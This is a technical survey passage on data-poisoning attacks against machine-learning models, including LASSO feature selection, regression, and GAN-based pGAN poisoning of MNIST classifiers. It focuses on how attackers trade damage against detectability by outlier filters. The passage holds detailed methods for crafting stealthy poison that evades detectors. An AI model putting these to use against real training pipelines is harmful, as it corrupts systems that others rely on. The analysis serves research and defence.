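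Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on a detector of malicious PDF files that counts how often each of 114 keywords appears. With 300 clean training files and 75 poisoned ones (20% of the total), the LASSO's error rose from about 2% to about 20%. With less than 5% poison, the features the LASSO selected already overlapped with its original selection little more than a random choice would. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only a surrogate sample of files. Xiao and colleagues had to cap each keyword count at 20 (the box constraint) because an attacker free to add any number of keywords could influence training without limit.

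Frederickson and colleagues repeated the attack on a synthetic dataset with two features. The poisoning point moved outwards until it reached the edge of the box. They object that nothing in the application justifies the location of that edge. Pixel values have fixed limits, but many other features do not. For example, the longest run of capital letters in their spam dataset and income in their credit dataset have no upper limit. A box well inside the clean data makes the poison inconspicuous but almost harmless, while a box far outside the data makes it damaging but obvious. By choosing the box, the attacker therefore determines both damage and detectability without considering any detector.

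Their first experiment tested how easily these poisons could be detected. For each of three datasets (e-mails, credit applications, and the 1984 voting records of members of the US House of Representatives), they made two poisoning points with the original attack, mixed them with 40 clean examples, and scored all 42 with four detectors. The nearest-neighbour distance, the one-class SVM and the isolation forest gave the poison the highest scores on every dataset, so a defender using any one of them could have removed all the poison and no clean data by discarding the two highest-scoring examples. The local outlier factor sometimes ranked a clean example above a poisoned one.

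This is a small test, since a real defender would score a whole training set and face more than two poisoning points, but independent work from the same year supports its result. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) studied a similar classifier and found that poison optimized only for damage lies far from genuine data, so a filter removes much of its effect. They also tried flipping the labels of genuine examples. This did less damage than the optimized attack to an unfiltered model, but it was much harder to detect and so did more damage once the defender filtered the data. Koh and colleagues found label flips weak against filters, but they compared them with attacks designed to pass those filters.

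### Two ways to score an outlier

The remedy that Frederickson and colleagues propose is to change the objective to

$$
\mathcal{W}'(x_c)=\mathcal{W}(x_c)-\phi\,\Lambda(x_c),
$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how much of an outlier the point is, and $\phi$ is the evasion weight. At $\phi=0$ the attack is the original one, and larger values make it stealthier. The attacker's gradient changes just as simply, by subtracting $\phi$ times the gradient of $\Lambda$. Ideally $\Lambda$ would match the defender's own detector. Since the attacker seldom knows what that is, they recommend a surrogate detector, and they chose two whose gradients are easy to compute.

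One is a distance threshold. Let $x'$ be the example nearest to the poisoning point, and let $d_{\text{att}}$ be a distance that the attacker sets below the threshold the defender is likely to use. Then

$$
\Lambda(x_c)=\begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } \lVert x_c-x'\rVert>d_{\text{att}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The penalty is infinite for any poison point farther than $d_{\text{att}}$ from every example, so in practice it is a hard constraint. Its weight $\phi$ has no effect, because any positive multiple of infinity is still infinite. The attacker instead controls the trade-off between attack strength and stealth through $d_{\text{att}}$, with smaller values giving stealthier poison.

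That region follows the individual examples, so unlike the regions Koh and colleagues used for their centroid and slab detectors, it can have holes or separate pieces. It is then not convex, and their proof that two distinct poisoning points are enough no longer applies. When a point leaves the region, Koh and colleagues move it back to the nearest accepted position and continue, so it can slide along the edge to a more damaging place. Frederickson and colleagues stop the optimization at the edge, which makes the result depend more on where the point started.

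Their other choice is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour $x_k$, raised to a power $P$:

$$
\Lambda(x_c)=\lVert x_c-x_k\rVert_2^{P}.
$$

This is a true penalty because it is finite and grows gradually, and $\phi$ determines how much damage the attacker gives up to reduce it. But the poisoning point often became stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. Frederickson and colleagues attribute this to a discontinuity, because the $k$-th neighbour changes abruptly as the point moves. Strictly, the penalty's gradient changes direction abruptly, while the distance stays continuous because two examples are equally far from the point when they swap places.

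The trap appears in a made-up case with clean examples at 0 and 10 on a line, $k=1$, $P=2$ and $\phi=0.1$. Damage rises by 0.5 for each unit the poisoning point moves to the right. Near the example at 0, the objective is $0.5x-0.1x^2$, which peaks at 0.625 when $x=2.5$. It falls to zero at the midpoint, $x=5$, where the example at 10 becomes the nearest and the penalty starts to shrink. The objective then climbs to a much higher peak of 5.625 at $x=12.5$. An optimizer that only moves uphill from 0 stops at the lower peak.

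For this reason, Frederickson and colleagues dropped the neighbour penalty from their experiments. They used the distance threshold in all their later tests, which concern evasion and how much damage the attack loses to achieve it. Their paper is therefore evidence about a hard constraint on distance, although it is best known for its penalty formula.

### What changing the weight does

A simpler illustration, also with invented numbers, shows what an attacker can expect from a finite penalty. A defender estimates an average from 99 clean points with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker adds one poisoning point at position $x$, which may lie anywhere between $-10$ and 10, and this moves the average to $x/100$. Suppose that damage is the size of the shift and that the penalty is $w x^2$, where $w$ is the evasion weight. For positive $x$ the attacker maximizes

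$$
\frac{x}{100}-w x^2,\qquad\text{which is largest at}\qquad x=\frac{1}{200\,w}.
$$

With $w=0.001$ the poison sits at 5 and shifts the average by 0.05. With $w=0.0025$ it sits at 2 and shifts the average by 0.02. The position changes smoothly with the weight, so an attacker can reach any compromise between damage and detectability. If the clean points follow a normal distribution, a point at 5 stands out, but a point at 2 doesn't, because four or five of the clean points probably lie further out. The attacker can also make up for the lost damage by adding more points. Three poisoning points at 2 shift the average by 0.059, more than one point at 5 does.

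Now suppose that damage is the square of the shift, which is the relevant measure for an attacker who wants to raise a mean squared error. The objective becomes

$$
\frac{x^2}{10{,}000}-w x^2=(0.0001-w)\,x^2 .
$$

For any weight $w$ below 0.0001, the best position is at the boundary, 10 or $-10$. For any weight above 0.0001, it is 0, where the poison has no effect. At exactly 0.0001, every position is equally good. No weight makes 2 or 5 the single best position, and raising $w$ from 0.000099 to 0.000101 moves the poison from the edge of the permitted range to the middle of the clean data.

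The jump occurs because damage and penalty now grow in fixed proportion. A weighted sum can pick out a compromise only if each further unit of risk adds less damage than the one before. If each unit adds more, the best choice is always one of the extremes. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the general version of this result and warns against weighted sums when nobody knows the shape of the trade-off in advance. A hard constraint avoids this problem. If the attacker requires $x$ to lie between $-2$ and 2, the poison ends up at distance 2 from the mean under either measure of damage.

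Searching for local optima does not recover the missing compromises here, because the squared objective has no local maximum strictly between the centre and the edge. *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* (2026), a paper on engineering design, notes that a weighted sum can still reach such compromises if the solver settles for locally best solutions. Here, the attacker needs a penalty with a different shape instead.

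### A risk term for regression

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues faced this problem because their attacker wants to raise the mean squared error of a regression model. They give the attacker two objectives at once:

$$
\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\;\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}},w^\star),\qquad
\min_{\mathcal{D}_p}\;\mathcal{R},
\qquad\text{subject to}\quad
w^\star\in\arg\min_{w}\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}\cup\mathcal{D}_p,\,w).
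$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training set, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}}$ is a separate clean set on which the attacker measures damage, $w^\star$ is the model the defender ends up with, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the risk of detection. To solve the problem they combine the objectives into one:

$$
\max_{\mathcal{D}_p}\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{val}},w^\star)-(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{R},
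\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .
$$

Although $\alpha$ is called the stealth factor, it multiplies the damage, so a higher $\alpha$ means a more damaging and less stealthy attack. At $\alpha=1$ the attacker ignores detection, and $\alpha=0.1$ is the stealthiest setting tested. The evasion weight is $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha$ corresponds to $\phi=(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ in the notation of Frederickson and colleagues, which is 0 at $\alpha=1$, 1 at $\alpha=0.5$, and 9 at $\alpha=0.1$.

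They prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because the attacker may not know the defence, and even a known defence can have a very complicated rejection region. They also prefer it because they consider some hard-constraint methods, including that of Koh and colleagues, intractable. That seems too strong as a general statement, since the fastest of Koh and colleagues' attacks took 27 seconds on the Enron data, although it targeted a linear classifier with a convex loss. The 2026 method still has one hard constraint in addition to the penalty, a box on features and labels.

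Many regression defences reject points that a model fits badly, so the obvious risk term is the loss of the poison under a clean model, $\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_p,w_{\text{cl}})$, where $w_{\text{cl}}$ is the model trained on clean data alone. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues dismiss this term as redundant because, in their view, both it and the attacker's goal favour points close to the regression line. This explanation is hard to follow, since an attacker who aimed only to raise error would move the poison away from the line.

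The squared example above gives a clearer reason. Suppose the features of one poisoning point are fixed and its label is a height $r$ above the clean regression line. In linear regression the fitted parameters shift in proportion to $r$, so the validation error rises roughly in proportion to $r^2$. The point's loss under the clean model is $r^2/2$. The ratio of damage to risk is again nearly fixed, so whatever the penalty weight, the best position is either on the line or at the edge of the box.

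Their solution is to multiply two losses:

$$
\mathcal{R}=\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_p,w_{\text{cl}+})\;\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_p,w_{\text{cl}-}).
$$

The models $w_{\text{cl}+}$ and $w_{\text{cl}-}$ are copies of the clean model, one raised and one lowered by $\sigma$, the residual standard deviation. This is the typical distance of clean labels from the clean line. For a single poisoning point the formula reduces to

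$$
\mathcal{R}=\tfrac12(r-\sigma)^2\cdot\tfrac12(r+\sigma)^2=\tfrac14\,(r^2-\sigma^2)^2 .
$$

The risk is zero when the point lies one residual standard deviation above or below the clean line. It is $\sigma^4/4$ on the line, and far from the line it grows with the fourth power of the distance. The paper describes the product as penalizing points near the bounds of a "confidence interval", but the formula gives the smallest penalty there. A point at that distance is ordinary, since about a third of the clean points lie further out if the noise is normal.

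Because the penalty now eventually grows faster than the damage, a compromise exists for every weight. If the damage from one point is $a r^2$ for some constant $a$, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$
r^2=\sigma^2+\frac{2a\,\alpha}{1-\alpha}.
$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0, the best position moves smoothly outwards from $\sigma$ until it reaches the edge of the box. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues wanted this gradual movement from inlier to outlier.

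When the attacker optimizes many points together, the formula multiplies two averages over the whole batch. If every point lies $\sigma$ above the line, the average loss under the raised model is zero and so is the risk. If half lie $\sigma$ above and half $\sigma$ below, each average is $\sigma^2$ and the risk is $\sigma^4$, four times as high as for points on the line. The penalty therefore favours batches whose points all lie on the same side of the line. Each point looks normal, but a defender who examined the signs of the errors across a group might notice the imbalance.

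The risk also depends only on the clean model, so it does not change as the attacker adds more poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues justify this by assuming that the defender sets detection thresholds with clean data or a clean model. A defender without either must use a line that the poison has already shifted towards itself. The poison then looks less unusual than the risk term implies, so the attacker probably gives up more damage than necessary.

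### Putting damage and risk on one scale

The weight is of little use if one objective is numerically far larger than the other. In the example of the estimated average, with $\sigma=1$ and the poison allowed up to 10 units from the mean, the validation loss rises only from 0.5 to 0.505 as the poison moves from the centre to the edge, while the risk at the edge is about 2,450. The best position is indistinguishable from 1 with either $\alpha=0.5$ or $\alpha=0.9$. To place the poison at 5, the attacker would have to set $1-\alpha$ to about four millionths.

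Carnerero-Cano and colleagues show the same problem on synthetic data with one feature between $-5$ and 5 and labels that follow $y=0.8x$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.2. Without rescaling, the poison changed suddenly from outliers at $\alpha=1$ to inliers at 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

To address this, they divide each objective by a reference value. For the risk, they first run the attack with $\alpha=1$ and record the largest risk of any batch. This approximates the worst case, since an attacker who ignores detection produces the most conspicuous poison. The damage is harder to normalize because it depends on the poison already in the training set. They optimize the poison one batch at a time, fixing each before starting the next. The reference for each batch is the validation loss of the model trained on the clean data and all earlier batches. The attacker therefore maximizes how much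 worse each batch makes the current model. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic and not the true maximum.

The table applies these rules to the estimated-average example, with a single batch of one point, and gives the best distance from the mean for several values of $\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Without normalization, box edge at 10 | Normalized, box edge at 10 | Normalized, box edge at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
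| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 2.99 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 8.52 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 19.8 |

Normalization makes $\alpha$ usable, but the meaning of a given value still depends on the box that bounds the poison. Doubling the permitted range raises the reference risk about sixteenfold. At $\alpha=0.5$, this moves the poison from a distance of 1.22, where it is unremarkable, to 2.99, where a defender could reasonably suspect it. So the arbitrary boundary that Frederickson and colleagues objected to affects the result even when the poison never reaches it. The damage reference also changes with every batch and every value of $\alpha$. Two attacks with $\alpha=0.3$ on different datasets therefore need not be equally hard to detect, and only a test against a detector can establish how stealthy either one is.

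### Working out which way to move the poison

To improve the poison, the attacker needs the gradient of the combined objective with respect to every feature and label of every poisoning point. Researchers call this the hypergradient because it passes through another optimization, the defender's training. The risk term is easy to differentiate because the clean model stays fixed, but the damage term is hard.

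The influence attack of Koh and colleagues uses a formula that holds at the exact minimum of the training loss and involves the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives. For a model with $d$ parameters, computing that inverse directly takes time proportional to $d^3$ and memory proportional to $d^2$, according to *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023). An iterative solver avoids computing the inverse, but the attacker must still train the model to convergence before every update of the poison, which can be impractical for a large neural network.

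The 2026 attack uses reverse-mode differentiation instead. The attacker trains the model for a limited number of steps $T$, each of the form

$$
w^{(t+1)}=w^{(t)}-\eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w^{(t)}),
$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attacker then goes through the steps in reverse order. At each one, the chain rule shows how a small change in the parameters at that moment would have altered the final objective, and how much each poisoning point contributed to the change. Adding up the contributions gives the hypergradient. The calculation never needs the full matrix of second derivatives, only its product with a vector, which costs about as much as an ordinary gradient.

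The computing resources needed for backward differentiation grow with $T$ times $d$ and hardly at all with the amount of poison. Differentiating forwards during training would avoid storing the intermediate models, but the time and memory needed grow with the number of poisoned values. In the experiments on a loan dataset with 88 features, each batch has 252 poisoning points and therefore more than 22,000 feature values, so backward differentiation needs far fewer resources.

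Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use the hypergradient to move every point a small step uphill, clip it to the box, and retrain, for 50 to 150 rounds per batch. The points start as copies of randomly chosen training examples, and the finished batch replaces clean examples, so the size of the training set does not change. The attack adjusts labels as well as features, which is possible because regression labels are continuous. In classification, attackers usually fix the label in advance because it cannot change by small amounts.

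Stopping the simulated training early is normally an approximation, but it did not put the attacker at a disadvantage in these experiments, because the defender trained with the same learning rate and for the same number of steps as the attacker had simulated (30 to 100, depending on the dataset and model). For linear regression, both also started with all parameters at zero. In the later tests against regression defences, the attacker therefore has correctly predicted the training procedure but does not know the defence.

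The attacker also has to predict how strongly the defender regularizes the model. In 2023, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues criticized earlier attacks, including that of Xiao and colleagues, for keeping this strength constant regardless of the amount of poison. They found that when a defender retunes it on a small trusted dataset after the poisoning, the chosen strength rises with the amount of poison and weakens the attack. They argue that measuring damage at a fixed strength probably overestimates it. The 2018 experiments kept $\lambda$ at 0.1. The 2026 experiments use no regularization, because tuning it on clean data produced a value too small to matter. Tuning it on trusted data after the attack might have produced a larger value, but the 2026 paper does not test that defence.

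## Training a generator against a discriminator and a classifier

The attacks described so far optimize each poisoning point directly. That is manageable against a linear classifier, where two distinct points can be enough. Against a neural network, the attacker may need thousands of points and has to simulate the defender's training again after every round of changes. An attacker can instead train a network to generate the poison. The attacker then optimizes one set of parameters, however many points the attack needs, and can draw new points from the finished network with very little computation. Frederickson and colleagues and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues defined their detection penalties with formulas, but an attacker with a generator can train a second network to recognize the poison and use its output as the penalty.

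### How a generative adversarial network works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced this way of training two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ receives either a genuine example or a generated one and outputs its estimate of the probability that the example is genuine. Both networks train on one quantity:

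$$
\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big].
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, over genuine examples in the first term and over generated ones in the second. The discriminator raises the total by giving high probabilities to genuine examples and low ones to generated examples, and the generator lowers it by producing samples that the discriminator classifies as genuine. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. In practice, training alternates between a few steps for the discriminator and one for the generator.

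For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_x(x)/(p_x(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_x$ and $p_g$ are the probability densities of genuine and generated data. If the two distributions are identical, the output is one half everywhere and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the generator does best by reproducing the genuine distribution exactly, and that training converges to this point if the generator can represent any distribution. According to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to these networks, the convergence result doesn't apply in practice, because training adjusts the networks' parameters and the problem is not convex in those parameters.

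### A faster attack with no limit on detectability

*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a generator to speed up poisoning. The slower baseline starts from an ordinary image with a wrong label. The target network takes a training step on it, and the attacker measures how much the network's loss rises on a group of normal images. To decide how to change the image, the attacker nudges each input value in turn and repeats the measurement, which takes 784 trials per round for a handwritten digit from MNIST and 3,072 for a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10.

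The faster method replaces these trials with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds it. In each round the autoencoder produces a poisoned image, the target network takes a training step on it, and the attacker measures the loss on normal images. The change in that loss since the previous round acts as a reward, which the attacker combines with a gradient to update the autoencoder. The attacker computes this gradient with respect to the normal images, not the poisoned one, so it is only a heuristic for the direction of greatest damage.

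The table gives the average time to make one poisoned image and the lowest accuracy the target network reached. The clean networks scored 96.8% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and size of the normal group | Time, pixel by pixel | Time, autoencoder | Accuracy, pixel by pixel | Accuracy, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 346 s | 3.9 s | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| MNIST, 10 images | 4.2 s | 3.8 s | 9.7% | 16.4% |
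| CIFAR-10, 1,000 images | 3,448 s | 14.4 s | 20.5% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 images | 260 s | 12.6 s | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The largest speed-up is 239-fold, on CIFAR-10 with the large group, and there is hardly any on MNIST with the small group. The accuracy figures do not correspond to any poisoning fraction, because each update of the target network uses only the poisoned image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regular retraining on a larger scale could weaken the attack.

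The paper calls the target network the "discriminator", although it never judges whether an image is genuine. The method does not reward the autoencoder for staying close to normal data, and the paper proposes a defence based on this. The defender records a warning whenever a training example's loss exceeds a threshold, and checks the model's accuracy after enough warnings. On MNIST images with artificial labels, the smallest poisoned loss was clearly higher than the largest normal one, so a defender could have used a loss threshold to reject every poisoned example without discarding any clean data.

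### The three networks of pGAN

*Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) added an actual discriminator. Its method, pGAN, trains three networks together. The generator produces poisoning points that carry a label of the attacker's choosing. The discriminator is trained to distinguish them from genuine examples with that label. The classifier stands in for the defender's model and trains on a mixture of genuine and poisoned data.

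The main analysis assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the loss and the model. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in most practical cases but defend it as a worst case. An attacker who knew less could use a surrogate classifier. The attacker sets both the features and the label of each poisoning point, and Koh and colleagues found this kind of control necessary against a filter.

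The discriminator's objective is

$$
\mathbb{V}(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z\,|\,Y_p))\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_x(x|Y_p)}\big[\log D(x\,|\,Y_p)\big],
$$

where $Y_p$ is the set of classes whose labels the poison carries. It is the objective of an ordinary generative adversarial network, restricted to those classes. The restriction matters for evasion. If the poison carries the label "5", the discriminator compares it with genuine fives and not with digits in general, so a clear three labelled "5" would be easy to catch, even though a detector that ignored labels might accept it.

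The classifier's objective is

$$
\mathbb{W}(C,G)=-\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathcal{L}_C(G(z\,|\,Y_p))\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_x}\big[\mathcal{L}_C(x)\big]\Big).
$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classifier's loss on an example. In earlier formulas $\lambda$ was the regularization strength, but here it is the fraction of the whole mixture that is poisoned while the attacker trains the generator. The genuine examples come from all classes. The expression is the negative of the training loss, so a classifier that maximizes $\mathbb{W}$ is training normally on poisoned data.

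pGAN combines the two:

$$
\min_G\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\;\alpha\,\mathbb{V}(D,G)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{W}(C,G),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .
$$

The evasion weight is $\alpha$, so a higher value means stealthier poison. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues later used $\alpha$ with the opposite meaning. The discriminator appears only in the first term and the classifier only in the second, so the two can train independently, but the generator has to satisfy both terms.

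### What the evasion weight does at its extremes

At $\alpha=1$ the classifier no longer affects training, and the model is a conditional generative adversarial network. Mirza and Osindero (2014) built such networks in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* by feeding the class label to both the generator and the discriminator, which lets a user request a particular digit. An ideal generator at this setting produces ordinary fives labelled "5". They are undetectable because they are not poison, and adding them to the training set would do no harm beyond making fives more common.

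At $\alpha=0$ the discriminator no longer affects the generator, so only the generator's output layer limits the poison. On image data that layer keeps every pixel within a fixed range, much like the box constraint of Xiao and colleagues. Muñoz-González and colleagues regard pGAN at this setting as a rough substitute for the bilevel attacks that ignore detection, and one that needs less computation.

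Between the extremes, a weighted sum causes fewer problems here than it did for a single poisoning point, which could jump from the centre of the clean data to the edge of the permitted range. A generator produces a whole distribution, so it can put part of its poison in a risky region and the rest in a safe one. Both terms of the ideal pGAN objective are convex in that distribution, so every efficient compromise between them is optimal for some $\alpha$. Networks of limited size, trained by gradient steps, may still miss some of these compromises.

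### One round of training

For the image experiments, each round consists of four steps for the discriminator, four for the classifier and one for the generator.

1. The attacker draws a batch of generated points and a batch of genuine points with the poison's label, and adjusts the discriminator to separate them better.
2. The attacker draws new poison and a batch of genuine points from all classes, and adjusts the classifier to lower its loss on the mixture.
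3. The attacker adjusts the generator to make its points look more genuine to the discriminator and to raise the classifier's loss on them, in proportions set by $\alpha$.

The algorithm updates the generator least often because the generator's gradient is informative only when the discriminator and classifier have roughly adapted to the current poison. In the printed algorithm, the discriminator's step lacks the "$1-$" in front of $D(G(z\,|\,Y_p))$. As printed, this step would train the discriminator to classify everything as genuine, so the objective $\mathbb{V}$ above is almost certainly the intended rule.

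The third step treats the classifier as fixed, so pGAN needs little computation. Most of the attacks in the two previous sections could not do this, because they targeted the loss on clean data, which the poison affects only through the trained model. The pGAN generator instead tries to raise the classifier's training loss, which depends directly on the poison. Once the classifier has settled, a small change in its parameters barely alters this loss, so the generator loses almost nothing by ignoring how the classifier would respond to new poison. The drawback is that the attacker has to use the training loss as the goal.

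Early in training, when the poison is obviously fake, the term $\log(1-D)$ is almost flat and gives the generator little gradient to learn from. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore use a remedy from 2014, having the generator maximize $\log D$ instead. They also use dropout and batch normalization, and slightly soften the labels of genuine examples. These measures are partly meant to prevent mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly the same sample whatever its random input. Collapse may matter less to a poisoner than to someone who wants varied images, since Koh and colleagues proved that concentrated poison is no less effective against simple linear classifiers.

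### Why the discriminator should stay ahead

In an ordinary generative adversarial network, a discriminator accuracy of 50% suggests that the generator has learned the genuine distribution. In pGAN the generator is also rewarded for departing from that distribution, so a well-trained discriminator should always do better than chance. The attacker is looking for a balance at which none of the generator, discriminator and classifier can improve, but Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot use the discriminator's accuracy to decide when to stop training. They trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, 2,000 for MNIST.

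A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how far ahead the discriminator should be. If the networks are flexible enough to reach the balance, then wherever the generator places poison,

$$
1-D(x)=K\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\lambda}{\alpha}\;\mathcal{L}_C(x)\Big).
$$

The constant $K$ makes the poison's probabilities add up to one. The left side is the discriminator's estimate that $x$ is poison, and it rises with the classifier's loss on $x$. The generator gets a larger reward for points that the classifier fits badly, so it produces more of them until the increase in the discriminator's estimate cancels the extra reward.

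Suppose 95% of genuine fives are clear and have zero loss, the other 5% look partly like threes and have a loss of 3, and $\alpha=0.5$. If poison makes up 45% of the classifier's mixture, about 70% of the generated fives will be three-like. Given equal numbers of genuine and generated images, the best discriminator would then classify 82% of them correctly. An attacker who waited for accuracy to reach 50% would either stop too early, while the generator was only imitating ordinary fives, or never stop.

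### Why a small fraction during training gives weak poison

When poison makes up 3% of the mixture instead of 45%, only 6% of the generated fives in the same example are three-like, barely more than among genuine fives. The example holds the losses fixed, whereas a real classifier would fit some of the poison as its share grew, so the true difference is probably smaller. The direction of the difference agrees with Muñoz-González and colleagues' explanation that when $\lambda$ is small, the classifier's part of the generator's gradient is tiny beside the discriminator's, so the generator learns mainly to evade detection.

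An attacker should therefore train the generator with a large poisoning fraction, even if the real attack will use a small one. In most of their experiments, Muñoz-González and colleagues set this fraction, $\lambda$, to 0.9 times the data share of the class whose label the poison carries, which is about 45% for two equal classes. They also varied the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 on MNIST threes and fives, injecting 20% poison in every attack. Generators trained with low multipliers did less damage, and a multiplier of 1 was slightly less effective than 0.9.

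The generator's step in the printed algorithm does not include $\lambda$, which complicates the explanation. If the code matched the printed algorithm, a small $\lambda$ would not shrink the generator's gradient directly, so its effect would have to come through the classifier. A classifier trained on almost no poison gives the generator information about which points a clean model misclassifies, but not about which ones would still be hard to fit after the model had adapted to them.

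### Loss on the poison is only a proxy for damage

The generator's part of the objective includes the classifier's loss on the poisoning points but not its loss on clean test data. Steinhardt and colleagues' min-max attack also leaves out test loss and instead raises the loss on the whole training set. pGAN in effect replaces that attack's hard constraint with a discriminator. Training loss can rise without any rise in test loss. Suppose a classifier has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data, and an attacker adds poison that makes up 3% of the mixture and that the classifier cannot fit, with a loss of 5 per point. If the classifier ignores the poison, the average training loss rises about fourfold, to 0.2, but its predictions on clean data don't change and the attack achieves nothing.

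*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports MNIST experiments with a generator-based attack that added poison equal to 3% of the clean training data. When the attack targeted the loss on clean validation data, accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points for logistic regression, 1.5 for a fully connected network and 1.1 for a convolutional one. When it targeted the combined training loss instead, logistic regression lost 0.02 points, and both networks became slightly more accurate than without poison.

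pGAN does better than that comparison would suggest, since it caused drops of 2.5, 1.1 and 0.7 points on the same three models. Two differences may account for it. The attack in the comparison kept the true label of each image, while pGAN attaches one class's label to images that drift towards another class, so the poison contradicts genuine data. pGAN's classifier also trains on a great deal of poison. It can learn to fit any poison that does not conflict with clean examples, which leaves a high loss mainly on the points that do conflict. Those are the points that should push the decision boundary. Neither difference turns the training loss into a measure of damage, but both should bring the two closer together.

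The same objective may expose the poison to a loss filter. It trains the generator to produce points that the classifier fits badly, and a defender can train a model on all the data and remove the points that it fits worst. The original min-max attack had the same weakness, and pGAN has no equivalent of the decoy model that Koh and colleagues used to fix it. In the example of clear and three-like fives, a defender who rejected every image with a loss of 3 would remove 70% of the poison at a false positive rate of 5%. The discriminator receives the example and its label but not the loss, so it discourages badly fitted points only to the extent that they are rare among genuine ones.

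The published test, in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, does not support this worry. Removing the 3% of training points with the highest loss, about as many as there were poisoned points, reduced the accuracy lost to pGAN only from 2.52 to 2.49 points on logistic regression, from 1.09 to 1.07 on the fully connected network and from 0.74 to 0.73 on the convolutional one. The model may have already fitted the poison, or hard but genuine digits may have had equally high losses. However, the paper does not report pGAN's evasion weight, and the damage was small even without the defense, so the result covers only one mild attack on one easy dataset.

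### Two overlapping clouds

To show where the generator puts its points, Muñoz-González and colleagues drew 500 points from each of two slightly overlapping Gaussian distributions in the plane, one labelled green and the other blue. The poisoning points had the green label, the classifier was a logistic regression, and $\lambda$ was 0.8. All three networks took one step per round.

At an evasion weight of 1, the poison covered the same area as the green points. As the weight fell, the poison moved towards the region where green and blue overlap. At 0.2, most of it was still too close to genuine green points to count as outliers. At 0, it landed far from the overlap and well outside the genuine data. It could move that far because this generator's output had no upper limit. The result resembles the unconstrained poison that Frederickson and colleagues saw move to the edge of its box.

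Muñoz-González and colleagues take the last result as a sign that, when the weight is positive, pGAN does more than interpolate between the two classes and searches for places where the classifier is weak. A run without a discriminator is weak evidence for this, and the poison at 0.2 lay between the two clouds, where interpolation would also have put it. They also warn that the results would have been very different with a non-linear classifier.

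They then trained a new logistic regression, with no filter, on 40 genuine points plus 8 poisoning points (equal to 20% of the clean data). The poison generated without a discriminator moved the decision boundary strongly, while poison generated with any positive evasion weight they tried moved it much less. They attribute this to the simplicity of the problem, which has two features and nearly separable classes, and present the experiment only as an illustration.

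### Making threes look like fives

In the image experiments, the defender had a small trusted set and a nearest-neighbour detector for each class, as Paudice and colleagues had proposed. Most of these experiments used only two classes. The experiments also show how the damage varies with the evasion weight. Many poisoned digits labelled "5" differed from genuine fives only in the upper stroke, while others were recognizable fives that somewhat resembled threes. Among the clothing pictures, poison labelled "ankle boot" looked like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, and some genuine pictures were just as hard to classify.

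In one experiment, the attacker wanted a ten-digit classifier to read threes as fives. The attacker trained pGAN with a classifier that distinguished only those two digits and an evasion weight of 0.1. The victim network was trained on 10,000 images. Adding 4% poison raised the share of threes it read as fives from 1.1% to 13.1%, or from 11 to about 130 of the 1,010 threes in the MNIST test set. The overall error rose only slightly, as expected when an attack targets one digit in ten, so a defender who monitored only total accuracy could easily miss it.

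The poison is only 4% of the data, but it is concentrated in one class. A balanced set of 10,000 digits has about 1,000 fives, so the 400 poisoned images would make up roughly 30% of everything labelled "5" if they were added to the genuine fives, or 40% if they replaced some of them. Someone who supplies data for one class might manage this, but a contributor whose data are spread over all ten classes could not do it with 4% of the total. The result shows that the attack transfers from a two-class surrogate to a ten-class model, although the digits still came from the same source.

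### More training data, less damage

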